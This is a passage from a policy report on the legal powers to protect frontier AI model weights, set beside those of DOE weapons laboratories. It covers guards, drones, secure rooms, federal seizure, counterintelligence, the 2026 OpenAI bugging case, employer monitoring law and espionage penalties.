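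That was a small sum for a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year, and it did not end the problems. A Honeywell subsidiary later took over running Sandia, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $152,000 in another case of classified information on unapproved systems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NTESS Hit With $152K Fine for Misfiling Classified Information* (2021). In December 2022 the National Nuclear Security Administration proposed a further $205,000 penalty after someone brought unauthorized electronic equipment into Sandia's security areas. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022) again cited weak self-assessments and inquiries. Federal ownership evidently doesn't prevent carelessness with computers, but the government can at least investigate it and make the operator pay.

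Even this power may weaken. In May 2026 DOE issued a rule that would have made Part 824 expire after a year unless the Secretary extended it. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) gave the rules on access to classified information five years, on the grounds that they protect people, facilities and information. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9 after critics objected that regulations could lapse by default, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 824 expired, Section 234B would remain in force because only Congress can repeal it, but DOE would have no procedure for using it.

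The closest equivalent for a frontier developer is the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. That maximum is higher than DOE's, but the developer writes the framework and can keep its commitments modest. Developers can also put financial penalties for security failures into their contracts with landlords and guard companies.

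### Trespass, arrest and deadly force

Section 229 of the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE forbid unauthorized entry to its property, and DOE's rules make such entry a federal offense where it has posted warning signs. If a fence or wall encloses the property, an intruder faces up to a year in prison. Entering a fenced data center without permission is normally a state offense. The maximum penalty may not be much lower, but local police and prosecutors decide how seriously to take the case. The federal offense is useful against foreign spies mainly because it gives guards grounds to arrest them at the fence before anyone has proved espionage.

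Most of the laboratories' guards also work for contractors. Section 161k of the Act lets DOE authorize them to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. DOE's rules on this power, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*, apply to guards who protect nuclear weapons, special nuclear material, classified matter and nuclear facilities. Contractor guards can arrest a suspect only if the suspect is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it. They should hand the person over to federal officers or local police as soon as practicable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they should not question the person before then unless safety or security requires it or investigators have approved.

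The power to arrest is closely tied to federal property. According to a Department of Energy (2015) notice, guards can make arrests only for listed federal crimes that involve United States property in the custody of the department or its contractors, although the Act also allows arrests for criminal violations of the Act itself. A contractor's guard can therefore arrest someone for stealing a government disk. If the department assigned the same guard to a private data center, the theft of a company's own disk would not ordinarily qualify.

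DOE's rules let guards use deadly force only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or are not practical. Guards may use it against an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and to prevent the theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons or significant quantities of special nuclear material. The rules do not list classified information, so a guard at Livermore could not lawfully shoot an unarmed thief merely to stop a disk of weapons codes from leaving the site. Because the state does not authorize killing to protect data alone, the gap between weapons laboratories and frontier AI developers is smaller here than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

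Armed guards can also fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a government-owned nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on it. Some security cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms. The plant's operator soon ended its contract with the guard company. The activists were breaking federal law, but the guards could not use their federal powers to stop them until somebody noticed the break-in.

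The powers of a data center's guards depend on state law. In California, guards need a license, and a separate permit to carry a gun. They have essentially the same power of arrest as any private person, and must hand over a suspect to the police without unnecessary delay. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gives registered armed guards slightly more power by letting them arrest people for offenses committed in their presence on the property they protect. A developer can therefore get guards with somewhat more power by choosing its location. Guards in both states generally can't use deadly force just to protect property.

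DOE can also equip its guards with machine guns and armored vehicles, whereas federal law bars most private buyers from owning modern machine guns. Those weapons would matter in an armed assault on a data center. But a foreign intelligence service that wants a usable copy of the weights has good reason to avoid a gunfight, so a guard who notices an unfamiliar technician is probably more valuable than one with a heavier weapon.

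### Drones

Drones can photograph a site, carry equipment close enough to intercept wireless signals, or drop a device on a roof. In December 2016, Congress gave DOE the power to stop them, in a provision now at 50 U.S.C. 2661. DOE can track a drone over certain nuclear sites without its operator's consent, intercept the signals that control it, take over the controls, or destroy it with reasonable force. The original law covered sites that store or use special nuclear material and are either owned by the United States or under contract to it. DOE and the Department of Transportation had to identify each site before the power applied there.

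A private data center operator that did the same would risk committing serious crimes. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can bring up to 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone's radio link violates communications law, and intercepting its signals can violate wiretap law. DOE's statute expressly sets such prohibitions aside.

In December 2025, Congress extended the power to disable drones to trained state and local police in certain circumstances, but not to private companies. A developer can watch for drones with cameras and radar, call the police and keep sensitive equipment away from windows, but it would need a new statute before its own guards could disable a drone.

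### Shielded rooms

A company can buy a secure room of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. The government standard for these rooms is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). Thiergart and colleagues apply part of it to every place from which someone can reach the protected network, including a developer's offices.

The draft calls these places Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound, and cables and air ducts must not create gaps in it. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be unopenable and shielded against radio and optical spying. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from following an employee inside.

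Builders also shield the room, condition its power supply and leave out wireless devices to stop spies from studying the computers' electromagnetic emissions and power use. The racks that process model weights have their own shielding. Cables that carry traffic out of the room run through hardened pipes with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff have left sensitive material outside a safe, or within 15 minutes if they have locked it in an approved container.

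None of this requires government ownership, and specialist builders already do such work for defense contractors. But a typical secure room holds some desks and computers, while a large AI data center fills several buildings and draws as much power as a city. Thiergart and colleagues say that ICD 705 may need updating for AI. They would also let a company apply different parts of it depending on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage and the theft of training methods.

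The company would have trouble getting an independent judgment of the finished room. Under the draft, the company's security chief certifies the room but works for executives who need the data center to open on time. A government accreditor doesn't work for the contractor, and so can refuse to approve its room without risking their job. A developer could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring outside experts and giving its board the final decision. But people without clearances cannot check a room against the full text of one emissions standard that the draft uses, because the government has released only a redacted version.

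### Private plants that hold weapons-usable uranium

The state can impose very strict physical security without owning the site, as it does at two privately owned plants. BWX Technologies (BWXT) makes naval reactors and fuel near Lynchburg, Virginia, and its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services produces naval fuel material in Erwin, Tennessee. Both plants hold enough highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons.

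The plants operate under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities. The NRC requires the owners to employ armed guards who can defeat a specified kind of attack, and tests the guards with mock assaults. It also sets rules for alarms, barriers, searches and the tracking of uranium. Workers need federal approval for access to the uranium or to classified information. The NRC can send inspectors into the plants, fine the owner or suspend its license.

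Since 2005 the NRC has also had the power to let guards at licensed nuclear sites carry machine guns and other weapons that state or federal law would otherwise forbid. Congress granted this power by amending the Atomic Energy Act, without making the guards federal employees or buying the plants. The same year it extended section 229 of the Act to people who bring weapons or explosives into licensed sites. But the guards do not have the arrest powers of DOE's protective forces. The NRC's rules allow them to use deadly force in self-defense, in defense of others, or where other law permits it.

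The government learned that it needed such rules partly from a failure. In its early years, the Atomic Energy Commission relied heavily on companies' financial interest in not losing expensive uranium. In 1965 it found that NUMEC, a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never established what had happened to it. Some officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, but much of it may have been lost in processing. Despite its financial interest, the company had not kept records good enough to tell loss from theft.

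A frontier developer also has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, but losing them could harm the country more than the company. Judging by the uranium plants, a license could require some of the extra protection the country needs without a change of ownership. But federal law forbids possessing special nuclear material without authorization and has no such rule for training or keeping a model. Congress would have to create a similar licensing system for AI before the government could attach such conditions to privately held weights.

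The comparison also has a technical limit. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied model weights, because the original stays in place.

### AI models and data centers on federal property

Moving AI onto federal property can bring it under some of the state's physical powers, depending on what the government owns there. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for use by all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. DOE owns the computer and the building. The government controls the classified questions scientists enter and the answers they get, some of which may be Restricted Data. Neither side announced a sale of the model, so OpenAI presumably still owns it.

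The copy of the model on Venado has federal guards, cleared users and a network with no public connection, but these don't protect OpenAI's other copies. A foreign intelligence service that wanted only the weights could attack the company instead of Los Alamos, although it would still have to break into the laboratory to get the scientists' questions and answers.

In 2024 NNSA was already testing, in a top-secret environment, whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

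Data centers on DOE land divide ownership differently. In July 2025 DOE selected four sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies were to lease the land and pay for construction. Under such a lease, DOE keeps the land, and the tenant or its investors usually own the building and chips. The developer that trains a model there owns the weights.

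Leasing federal land would therefore give a private AI developer only some of the laboratories' powers. DOE could probably apply its trespass rules if the land stayed under its jurisdiction and it posted the required signs. Its guards could protect nearby federal property, but they would have a much weaker basis for arresting someone who copied the developer's weights, because the United States would own neither the weights nor the computers. The drone law would not automatically cover the building either.

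DOE could fill some of these gaps through the lease by requiring security inspections and approved construction, and could end the lease if the company refused. But DOE chose the four sites mainly to get data centers and power plants built quickly, and strict security would slow construction and might drive tenants away. The federal government plans high-security AI facilities as a separate project.

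### What a government takeover would require

If the government wanted all the powers of an owner, it could negotiate a purchase. Taking a site from an unwilling company would require authority from Congress. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to act.

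The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

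A president who seized a frontier developer's data center would need a better legal basis than Truman had for seizing the steel mills. Claiming that AI is vital to national security would not be enough, because the Court accepted that steel was vital and still ruled against him. Supporters of a seizure could argue that a sudden AI emergency would be more urgent than a strike and that Congress has never rejected a takeover of AI companies. Some justices in the majority left room for emergency action where Congress has been silent. But the argument would be risky, especially for a permanent takeover, since Congress would have time to pass a law.

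Some existing statutes allow seizures in narrower circumstances. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the president can take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. To use this power against an AI developer, the government would have to persuade a court that a model counts as such an article or material and that the order was valid. The Defense Production Act once contained a broader power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission operate licensed reactors and recover special nuclear material after Congress declares war or a national emergency, but it has no such provision for AI.

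The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. For land and computers, courts usually start from the market price. Model weights and training methods would be much harder to value because nobody regularly sells those of a leading developer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. The government would therefore have to pay for the weights as well as the disks that store them. Compensation for a whole frontier developer could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

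Once the government owned the weights, officials could classify them and hire the former owner to run the site, much as the government hires Triad. But the government could not force the researchers to stay, and it would still need criminal law or contracts to stop those who left from sharing training methods.

### Why a minority shareholding is not enough

Buying some of a developer's shares would be cheaper, but a shareholder does not own the company's property. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), a case about whether a foreign state's indirect stake in a company made that company an arm of the state. If the US government bought 10% of a frontier developer, the company would still own the weights, and the guards would still be protecting private property.

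In August 2025, for example, the government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and it took no seat on the board. The purchase did not make Intel's factories federal sites or subject its employees to DOE's security orders.

A shareholder can negotiate for additional rights. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar agreement with a frontier developer could require the government's consent before the company moved weights overseas or weakened its security. But the government could get the same promises through an ordinary contract, without buying shares. Neither a share nor a contract would give the company's guards federal arrest powers or permission to disable a drone, because Congress has reserved those powers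 for people and places specified in statute.

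## Federal counterintelligence and company security teams

Guards and fences do little to stop a spy who has authorized access. At the weapons laboratories, a federal counterintelligence office looks for such people and can call on the FBI, which can conduct searches and wiretaps that no employer can. Frontier AI developers have begun to build their own counterintelligence teams, partly by hiring from the same agencies. These teams can closely monitor the company's computers and buildings, but they have few lawful ways to learn what an employee does elsewhere.

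### DOE's counterintelligence office

DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence belongs to the US intelligence community, which includes the CIA and the National Security Agency, and has field offices at the weapons laboratories. Its officers can read classified reports on what foreign intelligence services want to learn and how they recruit people, and can warn the scientists who are likely targets.

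Much counterintelligence work is routine. When a Livermore physicist plans to speak at a conference in a country that DOE considers sensitive, a counterintelligence officer first explains how that country's intelligence services approach scientists, for example by offering paid consulting work. After the trip, the officer asks who made contact and what they wanted to know. One odd question may mean nothing, but the office can compare it with what other travelers heard and with reports from other agencies. A company can brief its travelers too, but it usually has only its own employees' accounts to compare.

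The office also helps screen foreign visitors and briefs the employees who host them. Federal law requires a background review before a weapons laboratory admits a citizen of a sensitive country to areas closed to the public. Since April 2025, Congress has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from those areas unless DOE grants a waiver.

Laboratory staff have little privacy at work. Under 50 U.S.C. 2425, anyone who uses an NNSA computer must first consent in writing to searches of it by federal investigators, and the consent lasts for three years after their access ends. Congress passed this rule in 1999, after the FBI had put off searching the office computer of the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee because it believed he had not consented.

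Counterintelligence officers can interview staff and study records, but they are not police. If DOE learns that classified information may have reached a foreign power, 50 U.S.C. 3381 requires it to tell the FBI immediately and to consult the FBI before taking further steps to find the source. If the FBI investigates, DOE must give it complete and timely access to employees and records. Congress imposed these duties on all federal agencies in 1994, after the CIA had been slow to bring the FBI fully into its hunt for the Soviet spy Aldrich Ames.

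A frontier AI developer generally has no duty to tell the FBI when it suspects an employee of spying. It can choose to do so, or it can dismiss the person quietly to avoid bad publicity, which leaves the suspect free to apply to a rival.

### Powers only the FBI holds

DOE's counterintelligence officers and company security teams cannot tap a suspect's home telephone, but in a spy case inside the United States, the FBI can seek permission to do so under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Attorney General must approve the application, and a judge of a special court then considers it in secret. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the telephone line or account in question.

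The standard is stricter for US citizens and permanent residents. The FBI must normally show that such a person is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power, in a way that may break criminal law. An order against them lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI can apply to renew it. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance at once, then apply to the court within seven days. Similar orders allow secret searches of homes.

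A national security letter gives the FBI less information but does not need a judge's approval. Under 18 U.S.C. 2709, a senior FBI official can require a telephone or internet company to hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, which can reveal whom the customer called and when. The FBI cannot use the letter to obtain the content of messages. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can usually forbid the company to tell the customer, although the company can challenge the letter in court. Related statutes cover bank and credit records.

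If a frontier developer suspected an engineer of meeting a foreign intelligence officer, the FBI could find out whom the engineer calls, whether the engineer has received unexplained money and, with a court order, what the engineer tells the officer. The developer can ask the FBI to investigate but can't make it do so, and the FBI might not share what it learns.

The FBI has also misused these powers. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had improperly issued national security letters and underreported their use to Congress. In 2020 the same office found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 FISA files it could review, though the department later judged nearly all the errors minor. A company security team with similar powers would have no special court or inspector general to check it.

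### How DOE built its system after failures

DOE's counterintelligence was weak in the 1990s, even though the government already had its secrecy powers. GAO reported in 1997 that Los Alamos and Sandia had checked the backgrounds of only about 5% of their visitors from sensitive countries between 1994 and 1996. The laboratories valued open scientific exchange, and DOE had relaxed its rules for them.

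US intelligence obtained a Chinese document containing secret details of the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which ordered the Department of Energy to create a counterintelligence office that reported directly to the Secretary of Energy. Edward Curran, an FBI veteran, took charge of the office that April.

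In May 1999 a House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US nuclear weapons. The Cox report described the laboratories as a target of Chinese spying for at least two decades. A more cautious intelligence community assessment, released a month earlier, concluded that China had obtained classified information that probably sped up its weapons development. But China had also used published material, talks with foreign scientists and its own research, and the intelligence community could not determine how much each had contributed. Several scientists later criticized the Cox report for overstating what the evidence proved.

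In June 1999 a presidential advisory board under former senator Warren Rudman reported on the laboratories' security. The board praised their science but described DOE as a bureaucracy that could not reform itself. It found that officials had resisted and delayed even Clinton's directive, and recommended moving the weapons program into a more independent agency. Congress largely followed the advice by creating NNSA that October.

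The reform left NNSA with its own counterintelligence office alongside DOE's, so an inquiry that involved both a weapons laboratory and another DOE site could have two sets of managers. In 2006, DOE merged its intelligence and counterintelligence offices, and Congress passed a law to bring NNSA's counterintelligence work under the combined office.

A similar division appeared in DOE's insider-threat program, which looks for employees, contractors and trusted visitors who might misuse their access. DOE set up the program in 2014, but in May 2023 GAO reported that DOE still had not carried out seven required measures. Independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but DOE did not formally track its response to them. The program's senior official worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office controlled incident analysis and response.

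GAO also found that DOE did not ensure that employees were trained to recognize and report possible insider threats. DOE had not clearly defined what its contractors had to do, even though contractors employ most laboratory staff. No law prevented DOE from fixing these faults. A frontier developer with a small, well-managed team could do better on training and internal coordination without any government power.

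### The teams that AI companies have built

Anthropic recruited 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, as Ma reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures come from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking firm, and are probably approximate because companies define such jobs differently.

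OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has also hired from the CIA, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

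Former officials on company security teams know how foreign intelligence services recruit people and how to run a discreet inquiry. They may also know whom to call in Washington. But they lose their legal powers when they resign. A former FBI agent at OpenAI cannot issue a national security letter or search the classified files they used at the bureau.

The companies have also changed their offices to restrict access. Constantin describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's premises, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

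Restricting access to rooms is of limited use if employees can find the same information on the company network. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in a single repository. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Staff had warned executives and the board about lax controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to the same report, which AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

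OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. A company can make this kind of change without anyone's permission, but former OpenAI researcher Will DePue argued that companies hold back because they fear falling behind their competitors.

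In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic also listed as a risk that people had sought jobs under false identities, and said it expected more to try. It warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that North Koreans using stolen or fake identities had obtained remote technology jobs at more than 100 American companies. An employer can make such fraud harder by requiring candidates to appear in person with original documents. But it can't search the federal records used for a Q clearance, so a well-prepared impostor has a better chance of being hired than of getting that clearance.

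### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

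OpenAI did much of the early investigative work. Its cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. On October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, company security staff found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, according to the complaint as reported in Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI* (2026). Investigators also found that he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing that AsiaOne describes.

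FBI agents arrested the former OpenAI worker on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. The complaint cites evidence from outside the company, including chatbot queries made through his wife's account about how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors later cited WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

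Prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). They also say investigators found dozens of recordings, along with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

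Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with illegally intercepting oral communications, or attempting to, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, and no court has found him guilty. His lawyers say he bought the family's tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged planting and planned to return. He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a US citizenship interview scheduled.

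Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail without naming a limit. On November 24 Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

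The case shows fairly clearly the limits of the company's powers. OpenAI could search its own conference room, review its video, check how an employee had used its software and dismiss him. It could not compel other companies to hand over his private messages or travel records. The complaint does not name the chatbot the wife used, but if it was OpenAI's own product, the company may have had her questions on its servers. Above all, OpenAI could not have kept him from boarding the flight on October 12. Its guards could at most have made a private person's arrest and called the police, while the FBI could arrest him and ask a judge to hold him.

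A weapons laboratory would have had earlier chances to prevent such a case. Its citizenship rule would ordinarily have kept Alfozan out of classified work, and a clearance holder would have had to report close contact with a foreign royal who was offering a job. A developer could write the same reporting duty into its contracts, but it would have more trouble detecting hidden contacts.

DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) that researchers wanted AI companies to control employees' access more tightly. Tighter control would help protect the files but would do less against the recorder. Alfozan was already barred from meetings in the conference room, so the useful measures would have been a locked door, a ban on personal electronics and regular searches for hidden devices, all of which a company is free to adopt.

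### What a company may lawfully monitor

The federal Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Alfozan, also limits OpenAI's security team. It forbids anyone to intercept a private conversation or electronic message unless a legal exception applies. Employers rely mainly on the exception for consent, which courts usually find when staff keep using a network after the company has clearly told them it monitors it.

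With such a policy, a frontier developer can record which files an engineer opens, scan outgoing email, block memory sticks and flag unusually large transfers. It can also inspect laptops it owns and read messages in its chat system. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court even held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential, because she had sent them from a work account after the company warned that it might inspect messages. In practice, a company can watch its own computers almost as closely as a weapons laboratory can, but California's privacy law requires it to tell employees what personal information it collects and why, and labor law forbids it to spy on union organizing.

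Recording speech is riskier because California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, while federal law requires only one participant's. OpenAI could not lawfully have hidden a microphone in the conference room to catch whoever was using the first one. Silent cameras are easier to justify, though California bans them in restrooms and changing rooms. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The California Supreme Court said that the camera intruded on the privacy of the two employees who used the office, but it ruled for the employer because the home had a good reason for the surveillance and kept it limited.

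Company security teams are mostly barred from reading employees' private accounts, even those opened on a company laptop. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court held that a fitness company violated the Stored Communications Act when it used a former employee's email password, saved on a work computer, to read his personal messages. California also forbids employers from asking for passwords to personal social media. Employers investigating misconduct there may ask to see relevant posts, but they cannot get a warrant if the employee refuses.

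In 2005 and 2006, Hewlett-Packard's investigators tried to find the source of leaks from the company's board by impersonating directors and journalists to obtain their telephone records. The chairwoman lost her job over the scandal, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a case brought by California. Congress then passed a law that specifically made it a federal crime to obtain telephone records by such deception. The FBI could have requested the same kind of records with a national security letter, but only in a terrorism or spying investigation, not to find out who was talking to the press.

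A company's options shrink further once its data leave its own systems. If a developer traced stolen weights to a rented server, it could ask the server's owner to preserve the evidence or sue to get it. Logging in to look for or delete the file would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorized access to computers and has no exception for victims of theft. The FBI can get a warrant for such a search. In April 2021, with a court's permission, it entered hundreds of hacked American email servers and removed malicious code that intruders had left.

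### Whether the agencies are keeping up

Companies benefit from these federal powers only if agencies notice the threat and have time to act. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In October, FBI Director Kash Patel called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, but an agency can give a problem high priority and still have too few people working on it.

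Federal agencies may sometimes have information about a threat to a company and fail to get anyone to act on it. Suppose surveillance showed that a chief executive's partner was passing information to Beijing. Intelligence officials might raise concerns, but the executive could continue to meet the president and his senior advisers. The company could not lawfully have carried out that kind of surveillance on its own.

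Besides help with vetting, NSPM-11 promises AI companies more threat intelligence. But companies and agencies are competing for the people who know how to use it. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said that demand for people with relevant experience exceeded supply. Most federal salaries are well below what the AI companies offer, so the companies may hire some experienced officers away from the FBI, leaving it with fewer to investigate the cases the companies refer to it.

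## Criminal penalties for disclosure and theft

Prosecutors can charge a weapons designer suspected of spying under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act of 1917, and some offenses under each act carry life imprisonment. They rely mainly on trade-secret law to charge an engineer at a frontier AI developer, and the maximum sentence under that law is 15 years. Judges often impose far less than the maximum in both kinds of case, partly because prosecutors can rarely prove the most serious charges.

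### The offenses and their maximum sentences

| Offense | State of mind that prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. 2274) | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life |
| Communicating Restricted Data (same section) | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way | 10 years |
| Acquiring Restricted Data (2275) or tampering with it (2276) | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life |
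| Disclosure by government or contractor staff (2277) | Knowing disclosure to an unauthorized person | None; fine of up to $12,500 |
| Gathering, disclosing or keeping defense information (18 U.S.C. 793) | Usually willfulness; gross negligence for some losses | 10 years |
| Giving defense information to a foreign government (794) | Intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
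| Economic espionage (1831) | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years |
| Taking information from a computer without authorization (1030) | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain or if the information is worth over $5,000 |

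The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who has the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so it applies to a thief or a journalist as well as to a physicist with a Q clearance. It also covers attempts and disclosure to any person, so prosecutors do not need to show that a foreign government received anything. The lesser offense, as worded in FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, fits someone who sold data for money and could see that a foreign country would benefit.

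The sections on receipt and tampering have no such lesser version. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is an offense only if the person has the required intent. The section reproduced in OpenJurist's *Tampering with Restricted Data* likewise requires intent for removing, concealing, altering or destroying documents used in federally funded nuclear research.

A Livermore physicist who tells an uncleared friend about a warhead, with no foreign country in mind, violates section 2277 but cannot go to prison for it. Prosecutors who want a prison sentence can use the Espionage Act, which protects information "relating to the national defense". Courts have interpreted that phrase broadly but generally require that the government has closely held the information and that its disclosure could be damaging. The Act is therefore poorly suited to protecting a private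 developer's model weights, even if the model has military uses, because the government neither holds the weights nor restricts access to them.

A developer's main protection is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors must prove much the same things about a trade secret as a company does in a civil suit, including its economic value and the owner's reasonable protective measures, but beyond a reasonable doubt. For economic espionage, they must also prove a link to a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that the last term is broad and includes any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors.

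Ordinary trade-secret theft requires no foreign link, but the secret must relate to a product or service in commerce. The law used to cover fewer secrets. In 2012, an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied trading software when he left the bank Goldman Sachs in 2009, because the bank used the software internally and never meant to sell it. Congress widened the law that December. The law probably now covers an AI model that a developer uses only for its own research, since the research leads to products for sale, though a defendant could still dispute this.

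The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act helps companies mainly against outsiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access by misusing files they are allowed to open. A researcher whose job includes working with a model's weights therefore does not violate the Act just by copying them for a bad purpose. The Act also sets a harsher penalty, up to 10 years in prison, for intruders who obtain Restricted Data or classified information and keep it or pass it on.

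### One copied file under both sets of law

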